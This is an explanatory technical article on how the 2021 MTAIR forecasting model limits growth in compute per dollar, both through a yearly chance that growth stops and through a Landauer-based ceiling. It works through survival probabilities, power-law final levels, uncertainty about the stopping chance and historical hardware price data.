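# Modelling the end of growth in compute per dollar: a yearly chance of stopping and a physical ceiling

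## Compute per dollar and the forecasting model that limits its growth

Compute per dollar is the number of arithmetic operations that one dollar buys. It has risen roughly exponentially for decades, and many forecasts of advanced AI depend on how much further it will rise. In 2021 the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), a group of researchers who map arguments about catastrophic risk from AI, proposed a model in which this growth can end in two ways. It has some chance of stopping each year, and it also ends if compute per dollar reaches an upper bound derived from Landauer's limit, the minimum heat that a computer releases when it erases one bit of information. The bound applies unless reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, makes it possible to exceed it.

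Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. At 10^14 FLOP per second, a chip performs about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP in a day.

Compute per dollar counts the cost of both hardware and electricity. Suppose the same chip costs $10,000, runs continuously for three years and uses $1,000 of electricity in that time. It performs about 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP for $11,000, or 8.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar (own arithmetic). Figures labelled "own arithmetic" are illustrations, not estimates by any cited author. The cost of compute is the inverse of compute per dollar, so a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other.

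Most of the historical rise in compute per dollar came from packing more transistors, the switches that carry out logic, onto each chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year or two. According to *Q&A*, an MIT News interview (Zewe, 2022), chips have mostly met or exceeded that prediction since the 1970s, though researchers began to warn early this century that the pace was slowing. The doubling time had already lengthened well before then, from about twelve months in the early years to eighteen for memory chips and twenty-four for microprocessors.

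Whether Moore's law still holds depends partly on whether it refers to transistors per chip or computation per dollar, since the two can diverge. The MTAIR team uses the term loosely in its model, to mean approximately exponential growth in compute per dollar from packing transistors more densely on flat silicon chips, without assuming a particular doubling time. Any further rise in compute per dollar after that source runs out is post-Moore growth.

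### Why the growth has to end

Exponential growth quickly uses up any fixed room for improvement. One component of the cost of compute is the energy that chips use. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research organisation Forethought, roughly estimates that operations per joule could rise by a factor of about 100 within the current chip paradigm, and by a factor of about a million if technology approaches Landauer's limit. At one doubling every two years, the first gain would take about 13 years and the second about 40 (own arithmetic).

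Energy is only part of the cost of compute, but it limits the gains from cheaper hardware. In the example above, a free chip would still need $1,000 of electricity, so compute per dollar would be only eleven times higher. Further gains would have to come from cheaper power or fewer joules per operation.

Economic limits may arrive long before physical ones. The MTAIR team cites the rising cost of research and chip factories as a reason to expect a plateau, or at least very slow growth, even if post-Moore growth starts out fast. A ten-year forecast can perhaps ignore these limits, but a forecast to the end of the century needs a stopping rule, because a trend extended without one eventually implies physically impossible chips.

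### The MTAIR model

MTAIR grew out of a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main hypotheses in AI safety and the links between them. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year of work, and Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it. They set out to add more hypotheses to the diagram and then turn it into a quantitative model that would let users enter probabilities and get, for instance, the chance of a given catastrophe.

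The team built the map in Analytica, a program for visual decision models. Each node in the network stands for a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity, and larger boxes, called modules, contain their own networks. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the estimate for the second, whether or not the first causes the second. The arrows never form a loop, and this restriction affects how the model treats hardware, as described below.

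The plan was to run this network by Monte Carlo simulation. In each Monte Carlo run, the software draws a random value for every uncertain quantity from a probability distribution and calculates everything that depends on it, producing one simulated future. After many runs, the share in which an event happens before, for example, 2050 is used to estimate the probability that it will happen by then.

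The event of interest here is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team defines it as machines able to perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or to learn them quickly. The model contains seven routes to it:

- evolutionary algorithms;
- current deep learning with ordinary improvements;
- hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods;
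- approaches based on cognitive science;
- emulation or simulation of a brain;
- neuromorphic systems, which borrow low-level processes from the brain without copying a whole one;
- a catch-all for methods that nobody has yet proposed.

Each of the six named routes has a hardware requirement and other requirements, such as software, training data or, for brain emulation, scanning technology and public acceptance. A route succeeds in the first year that all its requirements are met, and in this part of the model HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds. The team notes that taking the earliest of several uncertain dates biases the estimate too early, while waiting for the last of several requirements biases it too late. The team does not know which bias is larger and corrects for neither.

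The model needs a figure for available compute in every future year because it compares that figure with the compute that a route to HLMI requires and finds the year in which supply overtakes demand. It bases demand on five "anchors", which are estimates of the compute needed to train HLMI. For example, one counts the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another counts the computation implicit in the evolution of nervous systems.

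Four of the anchors come, with small changes, from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a write-up of forecasts from a tournament on existential risk, summarises her method: she estimated the training compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 architectures, then used forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when developers could obtain it. MTAIR uses the same inputs. Hardware prices and spending determine the compute available, and better algorithms reduce the compute required for the deep-learning route.

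Compute also affects the forecast indirectly. One node in the network represents whether hardware progress is the main driver of algorithmic progress. If it is, the model extrapolates algorithmic progress from growth in available compute instead of from time, so a halt in hardware progress slows progress on both sides of the comparison.

The same node affects a separate set of forecasts, which compare HLMI with other ambitious technical projects and past economic revolutions instead of modelling specific routes to it. In the hardware-driven version, each further doubling of compute has a probability of 1/(C + n) of bringing HLMI, where C is the number of doublings since the pursuit of HLMI began and n is a constant the team sets from the historical comparison. No further probability accumulates without further doublings, and the team notes that these forecasts give a high probability of very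 long timelines if compute levels off.

### From the current cost of compute to a plateau

A module named Hardware Progression supplies the yearly figure for available compute. Half of it calculates the cost of compute, in this order:

1. The calculation starts from the current cost. The team uses one figure for general-purpose processors, graphics processors and chips built for a single task, on the ground that similar trends apply to all of them.
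2. Compute per dollar then grows for as long as Moore's law lasts. Both the growth rate in this period and the year in which it ends are uncertain, so each run draws its own values.
3. After that year compute per dollar may go on growing at a new rate, r, which is also uncertain.
4. In each year of post-Moore growth there is a chance, p, that growth ends. The value of p is uncertain too.
5. Landauer's limit caps compute per dollar at some ceiling, K, unless reversible computing can surmount it.

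Much of the disagreement among technology forecasters is about the third step. Some expect growth after Moore's law to match or exceed the old rate, while others expect a sharp slowdown or an immediate plateau. The MTAIR team mentions several possible sources of continued growth: stacked (three-dimensional) silicon chips, optical computing, spintronics (which uses the spin of electrons to carry information), hardware specialised for the relevant algorithms, atomically precise manufacturing, and improvements that AI systems short of HLMI might find. The model uses a single number, r, to represent whichever of these works out.

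The last two steps limit growth in different ways. The yearly chance covers general setbacks, including technological dead ends and unaffordable factories, without distinguishing between them. It can end growth in the first post-Moore year or the sixtieth. The ceiling has one specific physical cause and applies when compute per dollar reaches a certain level, whatever the date.

Two hypothetical runs show the difference (own arithmetic). In both, Moore's law ends in 2030 with compute per dollar at ten times its 2021 level, and r is 15% a year. In the first run, the yearly chance of stopping ends growth in 2042. Compute per dollar has by then grown another 5.4-fold in the twelve years since Moore's law ended, to about 54 times its 2021 level, and it stays there. In the second run, growth never stops by chance, and the ceiling is 1,000 times the 2030 level. Growth reaches the ceiling around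 2080 and ends there, or continues past it if reversible computing works in that run.

### Dividing the budget by the cost

The other half of the module estimates how much money a project to build HLMI could spend. The budget for 2021 equals that of the most expensive AI project up to then. Spending on the largest projects was rising fast at the time, and the model continues that trend for an uncertain number of years, possibly none. After that, the budget generally grows in step with the world economy.

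There are two exceptions. If companies race to build HLMI, the budget rises until it is a similar share of world output to technology firms' research budgets. If a government takes up the project on a large scale, the budget grows to about 1% of the richest country's GDP. The precedents for this are the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. The team thinks a large government project is particularly likely when major governments are racing each other.

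The final step is a division:

available compute in a year = project budget in that year ÷ cost of compute in that year

A project's compute is its budget multiplied by compute per dollar. With $100 million to spend and 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a project can buy 10^26 FLOP. If compute per dollar grows by 30% a year and the budget by 3%, the project can buy about 18.5 times as much compute after ten years. If compute per dollar stops growing after the fourth year while the budget keeps growing, it can buy about 3.8 times as much (own arithmetic).

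The gap keeps widening after that, because once compute per dollar is flat, available compute can grow only as fast as the budget. If the budget grows 3% a year, a tenfold increase in compute takes 78 years, compared with about eight years when compute per dollar is also growing (own arithmetic). A route to HLMI that needs up to ten times the available compute when compute per dollar stops growing may therefore be delayed by as much as 78 years, unless better algorithms lower the requirement or somebody decides to spend far more.

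The model allows for spending on that scale only through the government project. In an economy of $20 trillion, 1% of GDP is $200 billion, which is 2,000 times the $100 million in the example and equals about 29 years of hardware growth at 30% a year (own arithmetic). This is a one-off gain, however. After the jump, the budget again depends on economic growth, and a government cannot repeat the step many times because the size of the economy limits what it can spend.

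The model does not include budget cuts. The team considers them plausible, particularly if AI research enters another "winter" of lost interest and funding, but expects budgets to recover before HLMI arrives. The module on the separate routes covers winters that delay HLMI in some other way, for example because current methods fail to scale.

### What the team left out

The team lists several omissions in its treatment of cost. The model doesn't account for specialised hardware helping some routes to HLMI more than others. A chip designed for today's neural networks could make deep learning much cheaper and do little for a detailed simulation of neurons, but the model uses the same figure for available compute for both. It also leaves out quantum computing and doesn't allow successive post-Moore paradigms to grow at different rates. The team left these effects out because they look complex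 and hard to model, though they may be important.

The last of these omissions concerns the yearly chance of stopping. Each run has one value of r and one stopping event, so growth cannot stall for a decade and then resume with a new technology. Hardware could plausibly develop that way, since a new kind of chip may need years of investment before it competes with silicon.

The model also cannot represent feedback well, because the arrows in its network never form a loop. The team gives two examples that it would have liked to capture. AI systems short of HLMI might speed up economic growth, which would raise budgets. Spending on hardware also affects its price, because large orders bring economies of scale and manufacturing experience, while a sudden surge in demand pushes prices up. Chipmakers also fund research largely from sales, so a levelling-off in AI developers' spending could help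 to end the growth in compute per dollar. MTAIR's calculation combines the budget and the cost only in the final division.

The team was also unsure how detailed the cost calculation should be. In the online discussion of the hardware model, one member wrote that experts probably had something more complex in mind than a single year in which Moore's law ends, but doubted that the simplification was decisive for anyone's forecast. A reply said it would matter to some people, who expect strong growth for a number of years and then growth less than 20% as fast. If hardware is the bottleneck, the exact year of the change could move their forecast dates for HLMI considerably.

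### Whether the team published values

The device was published in a sequence of eight online posts, which Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, introduced as a preliminary version of the model and an invitation to comment. The post that describes the hardware calculation gives no value or distribution for the yearly chance of stopping, the ceiling, or the probability that reversible computing gets past the ceiling. It does give figures for other quantities, such as 1% of GDP for a government project and a chance of roughly 9% a year that researchers propose a new route to HLMI, but the team presents several of these as rough or provisional.

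The values are missing because the posts mostly cover the first of the project's two phases, a qualitative map, rather than the second, a quantitative model with values from experts. When a reader hoped for an interactive version, a team member replied that the software already let users enter their own numbers and see updated results, and that the team had built a dashboard for this. The working files must therefore have held numbers of some kind. But the team member also said that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal questioning of experts, and nothing in the reply suggests that the numbers were carefully considered estimates. At the start of the sequence, the team had hoped to make the files available at least on request.

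The closing post, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, describes how the team planned to obtain values from experts. The team had tried its methods internally but not yet with outside experts. In the first exercise, participants sorted cards with AI safety terms into groups and explained their choices, without giving any numbers, so that the team could check whether people meant the same things by the same words.

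The post uses hardware as an example of a later, numerical question. An expert might give one distribution for the rate of hardware progress if early AI speeds up the economy, and another if it does not. The team would then have to change the model's structure as well as its numbers, because the 2021 hardware calculation does not make the cost of compute depend on economic growth.

A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022. Its abstract describes an initial software implementation that "can incorporate probability estimates or other quantitative factors", but gives no estimates for hardware or anything else.

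In 2023 the project released a model that anyone could run, along with an article, *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, but this model addresses a different question. The article starts from an argument in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the risk of catastrophe into a series of propositions: that people build AI systems capable of strategic planning, that such systems are hard to align with human intentions, and so on through to permanent disaster. The user assigns a probability to each proposition. A comment beneath the article suggests that the probabilities for the first propositions could come from a separate, more detailed forecasting model. The 2021 hardware calculation was meant to help with that forecasting.

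Only the structure of the two limits is available from the 2021 post, so anyone who wants to run them has to find values for p, r and K elsewhere.

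## The yearly chance that growth stops

In the simplest version of MTAIR's stopping rule, growth has the same chance p of stopping each year, provided it has not already stopped. Statisticians call this kind of chance a hazard rate. Together, p and the growth rate r determine the probability of each possible duration of growth and final level of compute per dollar. The formulas are short when p is known, but they change considerably when p is uncertain, as it is in MTAIR.

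### How long growth lasts

To last n years, growth has to escape a stop n times in a row. It escapes in each year with probability 1 − p, so:

probability that growth lasts at least n years = (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, growth has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, a 36% chance of lasting twenty and an 8% chance of lasting fifty (own arithmetic). The median duration is the value of n at which the probability falls to one half:

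median duration = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

If the yearly chance that growth stops, p, is 5%, the median duration of growth is 13.5 years. The median is 34 years when p is 2% and 6.6 years when p is 10%. The mean duration, (1 − p)/p, is longer than the median because growth continues for many decades in a small share of runs. When p is 5%, the mean is 19 years (own arithmetic).

If the yearly chance of stopping is constant, the length of past growth does not affect how much longer growth will last. At 5% a year, the median remaining time is 13.5 years, both at the start and after thirty years of growth. A 5% yearly chance is equivalent to about 40% a decade, which may be easier to judge for someone who thinks of hardware as a series of technologies that each last about a decade.

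A simulation can check each year whether growth stops, or it can draw the number of years that growth lasts in one step. For the second method, it takes a random number U between 0 and 1, divides ln U by ln(1 − p) and rounds down. If U is 0.3 and p is 5%, growth lasts 23 years (own arithmetic).

### A power law for the final level

Let M be the final level of compute per dollar, as a multiple of its level when post-Moore growth began. If growth lasts n years, M is (1 + r)^n. Reaching a given multiple m therefore takes ln m / ln(1 + r) years, and substituting that number into the survival formula gives:

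P(M ≥ m) = m^(−a), where a = −ln(1 − p) / ln(1 + r)

In a model with yearly steps, the formula is exact when m is an integer power of 1 + r and approximate otherwise.

This is a power law, or Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a value varies inversely with some power of that value (Newman 2004, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*). It arises here because the share of runs in which growth continues shrinks exponentially with time, while compute per dollar in those runs rises exponentially. Each tenfold increase in the level therefore reduces the probability of reaching it by the same factor.

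With p at 5% and r at 20%, a is 0.28, and the probability of reaching a given level roughly halves with each tenfold increase in that level. The median final level is about 12 times the starting level. Compute per dollar has a 14% chance of rising at least 1,000-fold and a 2% chance of rising at least a million-fold (own arithmetic).

The following table gives results for other values, without any ceiling (own arithmetic).

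| p | r | a | Median final level | Chance of at least 1,000 times | Mean final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.21 | 26 | 23% | infinite |
| 2% | 20% | 0.11 | 521 | 47% | infinite |
| 5% | 10% | 0.54 | 3.6 | 2.4% | infinite |
| 5% | 20% | 0.28 | 12 | 14% | infinite |
| 10% | 10% | 1.11 | 1.9 | 0.05% | 10 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.58 | 3.3 | 1.8% | infinite |

The median final level is very sensitive to p. At 20% growth, reducing p from 5% to 2% raises it from 12 to 521, because the median run has another 21 years of compound growth.

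The distribution of M depends on p and r only through a, the ratio of two logarithms. Growth of 9.5% a year with a 2.5% chance of stopping gives almost the same distribution of final levels as growth of 20% with a 5% chance, but takes twice as long to reach them (own arithmetic). Forecasting dates therefore requires both p and r.

### The statistical literature on random stopping

Statisticians worked out this result to explain why power laws are so common. Reed, in *The Pareto, Zipf and other power laws*, proposed that many of them arise when something grows in proportion to its size and then stops or is measured at a random time. For example, a person's income may grow by a roughly constant percentage each year, but a survey includes people who have worked for very different numbers of years. In another of his examples, which is closer to MTAIR's rule, a forest fire may spread in proportion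 to its size until heavy rain happens to put it out.

Reed and Hughes (2003), in *Power-law distributions from exponential processes*, state the condition as either a constant stopping rate in continuous time or a constant probability of stopping at each step. The second form matches MTAIR's yearly chance. For a population that multiplies by µ on average in each generation, Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, give the exponent for this form as log[1/(1 − p)] / log µ, which equals a when µ is 1 + r. They rule out a stop before the first generation, so in their version the chance of reaching year n is (1 − p)^(n − 1). This shifts every duration by one year and leaves the exponent unchanged.

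Their work also covers growth that varies from year to year. The final level still has a power-law tail, but with a different exponent. If compute per dollar grows by either 10% or 30% each year, with equal odds, instead of a steady 20%, the exponent rises only from 0.281 to 0.285 (own arithmetic). Ordinary fluctuations in hardware progress therefore make little difference to the result.

Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate matters more. If r is either 10% or 30% throughout a run, the chance of a 1,000-fold rise stays at 14%, but the chance of a million-fold rise increases from 2.1% to 3.4% (own arithmetic). Nearly all the probability of reaching very high levels comes from the runs with fast growth.

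Reed and Hughes compare their predictions with data on American incomes, the populations of 19,399 places in the United States, the sizes of internet files and the number of species in each genus of North American plants. In each case the largest values fall close to the straight line that a power law produces on logarithmic axes. This is reasonable evidence that the mechanism operates in large populations of similar things, but compute per dollar has only one history, so it isn't evidence that hardware progress has a constant chance of stopping.

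### Why the mean can be infinite

Growth stops after exactly n years with probability p(1 − p)^n, leaving compute per dollar at (1 + r)^n times its starting level. The mean final level is the sum of these products:

mean of M = p × (1 + x + x² + x³ + …), where x = (1 − p)(1 + r)

If x is below 1, the sum is p/(1 − x). If x is 1 or more, the terms do not shrink and the mean is infinite. With p at 5% and r at 20%, x is 1.14, so each later stopping year adds 14% more to the mean than the one before. At that growth rate, the mean is finite only if p is above 16.7% (own arithmetic).

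A finite simulation always gives a finite average, but the average does not converge as the number of runs increases, so it depends mainly on how many runs were done. For p at 5% and r at 20%, using ten times as many runs typically multiplies the average by about 360, because the larger sample is likely to include a few runs in which growth lasts decades longer (own arithmetic).

The mean is finite if we fix a date, but it is still not very informative. Fifty years into post-Moore growth, the mean level is about 950 times the starting level, while the median is about 12 times. Nearly three quarters of that mean comes from the 8% of runs in which growth has not yet stopped (own arithmetic).

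MTAIR's main output avoids the problem because it is the probability that HLMI arrives by a given year, which cannot exceed 1 however extreme a few runs are. For compute per dollar itself, medians and other percentiles are better summaries than the mean in such a model. A ceiling of K also makes the mean finite, since no run can end above it.

### When p is uncertain

Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of stopping, p, is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Growth has a 60.5% chance of lasting fifty years if p is 1%, and a 0.5% chance if p is 10%. The forecaster's overall probability is the average of these, 30.5%. Putting the average p of 5.5% into the survival formula instead gives only 5.9% (own arithmetic).

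The shortcut fails because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, so it rises more when p falls than it drops when p rises by the same amount. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. The gap widens with the number of years and the uncertainty about p.

For the same reason, a simulation has to draw p once for each Monte Carlo run and keep it fixed throughout. If the program draws a new p every year, growth continues through each year with an average probability of 94.5%, independently of every other year. Its chance of lasting fifty years is then 0.945^50, or 5.9%, the same as if p were known to be 5.5%.

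A forecaster who is unsure whether p is 1% or 10% does not know whether post-Moore growth is robust or fragile. That does not change from year to year, so p should be drawn once per simulation run. Fresh yearly draws would suit a world where growth switched at random between robust and fragile each year. The MTAIR team does not specify how often to draw p, so anyone rebuilding the model has to choose.

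Drawing p once per run also makes the average yearly chance of stopping fall over time among the runs still growing. Growth usually ends early in runs where p is 10%, so the runs that continue are increasingly those where p is 1%. The table shows the effect (own arithmetic).

| Years of growth | Chance of lasting this long, p drawn once per run | Chance of lasting this long, p redrawn every year | Average chance of stopping in the next year, p drawn once per run |
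|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 62.7% | 56.8% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 47.0% | 32.3% | 2.2% |
| 30 | 39.1% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 30.5% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 18.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The average falls because long-lasting growth is evidence that p was low all along, even though p never changes within a run. A forecaster who watched growth continue for thirty years would lower their estimate of p for the same reason.

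A model that uses a single value of p can match the survival chances in the middle column, where p is drawn once, at only one horizon. A yearly chance of 4.6% gives the right probability of lasting ten years, but matching the fifty-year figure takes 2.3% and the hundred-year figure 1.7% (own arithmetic).

Uncertainty about the yearly chance of stopping raises the top of the distribution of final levels more than the middle. With growth of 20% a year (r), replacing a known 5.5% chance of stopping with equal odds of 1% and 10% raises the median final level from 9 to 24 times the starting level. The chance of at least a 1,000-fold rise increases from 12% to 35% (own arithmetic).

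Uncertainty about p also makes an infinite mean more likely. If r is 5% and p is 5.5%, the mean final level is about 7. If p is instead equally likely to be 1% or 10%, which still averages 5.5%, the mean is infinite, because it is infinite when p is 1% (own arithmetic).

### Beta and Gamma distributions for p

Two possible values make the arithmetic easy, but most forecasters would want to allow for a continuous range. The Beta distribution is a convenient choice for a yearly probability because it covers the values from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). If growth lasts n years, the updated distribution is also a Beta, with β + n in place of β. The average chance of stopping in the following year is then:

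α / (α + β + n)

The parameters α and β act like counts of imaginary past stops and years of continued growth, and each further year of growth adds one to β. The larger their sum, the narrower the distribution.

The probability that growth lasts n years is the product of the yearly chances that it continues. With α = 1 and β = 19, the mean of p is 5% and the product simplifies to 19/(19 + n). Growth then has a 27.5% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 7.7% when p is exactly 5%. With α = 2 and β = 38, which gives the same mean but a narrower distribution, the chance is 18.9% (own arithmetic). Because the spread affects the result this much, it has to be based on evidence as much as the mean does.

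In continuous time, the Gamma distribution plays the same role. Let λ be the stopping rate, equal to −ln(1 − p), and give it a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β, so that its mean is α/β. Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over this distribution gives:

probability that growth lasts at least t years = (β / (β + t))^α

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), a paper on how the value of a reward falls with delay, gives the corresponding update, in which β becomes β + t after t years without a stop. The expected rate is then α/(β + t), which falls towards zero as t grows. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, write the survival probability in terms of the mean rate, as (1 + mean × t/α)^(−α), which makes the role of α easier to see. With a mean rate of 5% a year, the chance that growth lasts fifty years is 29% when α is 1 and 14% when α is 4.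 It approaches 8% as α increases and the uncertainty about the rate vanishes (own arithmetic).

Both distributions allow stopping chances arbitrarily close to zero, which strongly affects the final level. Under the Gamma version, the probability of reaching a multiple m falls as a power of the logarithm of m. This is slower than any power law in m, so the mean final level is infinite for any positive growth rate. A forecaster who believes that p cannot be below, say, 0.5% should exclude lower values from the distribution.

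### The same result in biology and economics

Sozou (1998) derived the continuous-time result in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, a study of impatience. A future reward is worth less if something might prevent you from collecting it, and a known constant hazard reduces its value exponentially with delay. People in experiments instead discount short delays steeply and further delays less, as if the hazard fell with time. Sozou showed that a constant but unknown hazard has this effect. If the hazard has an exponential distribution with mean k, which is the Gamma case with α = 1, the chance that the reward is still available at time t follows the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt).

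A hazard that truly falls over time could produce exactly the same curve. For a forecast made at the start of post-Moore growth, the two descriptions are interchangeable if they give the same survival probabilities. A modeller who cannot easily draw p once per run could instead enter the falling yearly averages directly.

Economists use the same mathematics to choose a discount rate for costs and benefits in the distant future. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) asked 2,160 economists what rate to use for projects to limit climate change. He found that their disagreement made the effective rate decline over time, even if each economist believed in a constant rate. He averaged the discount factors, e^(−rate × time), just as the hardware calculation averages survival probabilities. In *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2009) explains that the effective rate starts at the average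 of the possible rates and approaches the lowest, because compounding removes the influence of high rates.

Freeman and Groom (2014) show in *Positively gamma discounting* that the result depends strongly on the spread of the possible rates. If the possible rates are 3% and 5%, the effective rate over 100 years is 3.6%. If they are 1% and 7%, which have the same average of 4%, the effective rate is 1.7%.

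Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, argues that no standard account of social preferences generally justifies the economic method as a way to value future money. His objection does not apply to hardware, because averaging survival probabilities over the possible values of p is the ordinary way to calculate a probability when an input is unknown, and it involves no judgement about value.

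An objection from Freeman and Groom does carry over. They distinguish disagreement about ethics, which surveying more people cannot reduce, from differing forecasts of a single true value. When experts are forecasting the same value, each additional answer adds information, so the uncertainty left after a large survey is smaller than the spread of the answers. Freeman and Groom treated Weitzman's survey as no more informative than twelve independent forecasts and found that the effective rate over 400 years was 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method.

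A modeller who asks fifty hardware experts to forecast p and draws each run's value from their raw answers will probably exaggerate the uncertainty about p. The average chance of stopping will then fall too quickly, and long periods of growth will look too likely. But the experts read much of the same research and may share the same mistakes, so fifty answers could contain little more information than a handful. The experts also won't find out later who was right about p, because post-Moore growth can stop only once in the model.

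### Drawing p and r together

The draws of p and r may not be independent. A successor to flat silicon chips with plenty of room for improvement could bring both fast growth and a low chance of stopping. A technology that needs ever more expensive factories could bring slow growth and a high chance of stopping.

Suppose the stopping chance p is 1% or 10% and the growth rate r is 10% or 30%, each with equal odds. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least a 1,000-fold rise is 33%. It is 38% if fast growth always comes with the low stopping chance, and 27% if it always comes with the high one (own arithmetic). This correlation has a smaller effect than redrawing p every year, but a modeller can easily include it by drawing p and r from a joint distribution.

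### Is the chance constant?

A constant yearly chance is reasonable if growth ends because of unrelated shocks, such as a war that destroys chip factories or a financial crisis that halts investment. If two independent causes have yearly chances of 3% and 2%, the combined chance is 4.9% (own arithmetic), and it stays constant as long as both of them do.

Rising research and factory costs are unlikely to behave like this, because each further improvement should be more likely to be unaffordable as the technology advances. The first few post-Moore years could also be unusually risky, because nobody yet knows whether a successor to silicon will work at industrial scale. The yearly chance of stopping would then start high, fall once a successor is established, and rise again as that technology matures.

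The survival formula needs only a small change to allow for this. The probability of lasting n years becomes (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), with a separate chance for each year. Three versions with the same average of 5% over fifty years show how much the timing matters (own arithmetic):

- If the chance is 5% throughout, the median duration is 13.5 years.
- If it rises steadily from 1% to 9%, the median is about 24 years.
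- If it falls steadily from 9% to 1%, the median is about 8 years.

In all three, growth has just under an 8% chance of lasting the full fifty years. A constant p can therefore be accurate about the distant future but wrong by a decade or more about when growth is likely to end. That error matters for forecasts of HLMI in the next few decades.

The power law also depends on this assumption. If the stopping chance keeps rising, (1 − p)(1 + r) eventually falls below 1 and stays there, so the mean final level is finite. The extreme outcomes in the earlier table come from assuming that growth is no more likely to end after a million-fold improvement than at the beginning.

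As growth continues, uncertainty about p lowers the average chance of stopping, while a rising hazard raises it. If post-Moore growth lasted thirty years, that would suggest both that it was more robust than it first seemed and that it had used up more of the available improvements. A model with a constant but uncertain p includes only the first effect, so it is likely to be too optimistic about growth over very long periods.

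### Is the stop permanent?

MTAIR treats a stop in growth as permanent. If growth instead had a 5% yearly chance of stalling and, once stalled, a 10% yearly chance of restarting, compute per dollar would grow in about two thirds of all years in the long run. With 20% growth in those years, the long-run average would be about 13% a year, with no permanent plateau. Over the first fifty years, growth would occur in about 35 years on average, enough for a rise of roughly 600-fold, compared with a median of about 12-fold when stops are permanent (own arithmetic).

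The meaning of p therefore depends on what counts as a stop. A forecaster who includes temporary stalls will give a higher figure than one who counts only a final end to progress. If that higher figure is used in a model where stops are permanent, every stall becomes final. Anyone asking experts for p should define a stop as a halt from which growth does not recover within the forecast period, and should account for shorter stalls by lowering r.

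The model also simplifies by making growth stop abruptly, falling from 20% to zero in one year, when real growth could slow down over many years. Even slow growth adds up over the periods these forecasts cover. At 2% a year, compute per dollar would rise 2.7-fold in the fifty years after the supposed end (own arithmetic).

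## Evidence for choosing the yearly chance

The yearly chance of stopping, p, applies only after Moore's law has ended, and it is unclear whether that has happened. Moore's law ended in 2011 if measured by the cost of a transistor, but not if measured by the spacing of the wires on a chip, which the industry's roadmap still shows improving into the 2030s. There is therefore only a short record of post-Moore growth, or none, and every estimate of p has to rely on other evidence. The candidates are the long history of compute per dollar, narrower hardware trends that have already slowed, the costs of other technologies, and engineers' forecasts of when transistors will stop shrinking.

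### Eighty years of compute per dollar

The longest record is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which compares 253 computing devices with arithmetic done by hand. The inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of the fall came after a break in the trend that Nordhaus dates to about 1944, though he could not statistically distinguish that year from the years around it.

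Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extended the record to 2022, with separate figures for central processing units (CPUs) and graphics processing units (GPUs). CPUs are the general-purpose chips that run most software, while GPUs carry out many simple calculations at once, which suits them to AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025.

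The table converts the logarithmic rates of the two older studies into ordinary yearly growth (own arithmetic).

| Period | Hardware | Source | Yearly growth in compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | computers | Nordhaus | 57% |
| 1955–65 | computers | Nordhaus | 53% |
| 1965–75 | computers | Nordhaus | 44% |
| 1975–85 | computers | Nordhaus | 24% |
| 1985–95 | computers | Nordhaus | 110% |
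| 1995–2006 | computers | Nordhaus | 84% |
| 2000–05 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 57% |
| 2005–15 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 23% |
| 2015–22 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 3% |
| 2006–15 | GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 39% |
| 2015–22 | GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 21% |
| 2023–25 | AI chips | Epoch AI | 49% |

Growth never stopped in any of these periods, but its rate varied greatly. The slow decade after 1975 shows that a slowdown need not mean growth is ending. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, and the fastest growth in the record followed it.

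Something similar may have happened more recently. Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that a tenfold drop now seemed to take twelve. This means growth in compute per dollar fell from 78% a year to 21% (own arithmetic). She called the conclusion tentative because the price data were messy and different records disagreed. Growth in AI chips since 2023 has been more than twice as fast as the lower figure, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

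The choice of chip matters as much as the choice of period. Coyle and Hampton lacked data on how much computing people did on CPUs and GPUs, so they combined the two under three assumptions. For 2015 to 2022, the combined index implies growth of 4%, 15% or 21% a year, depending on the weight given to GPUs (own arithmetic from their logarithmic rates). Growth nearly ended in those years for an office that bought only CPUs, but not for an AI laboratory.

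### Did growth continue in 2025 and 2026?

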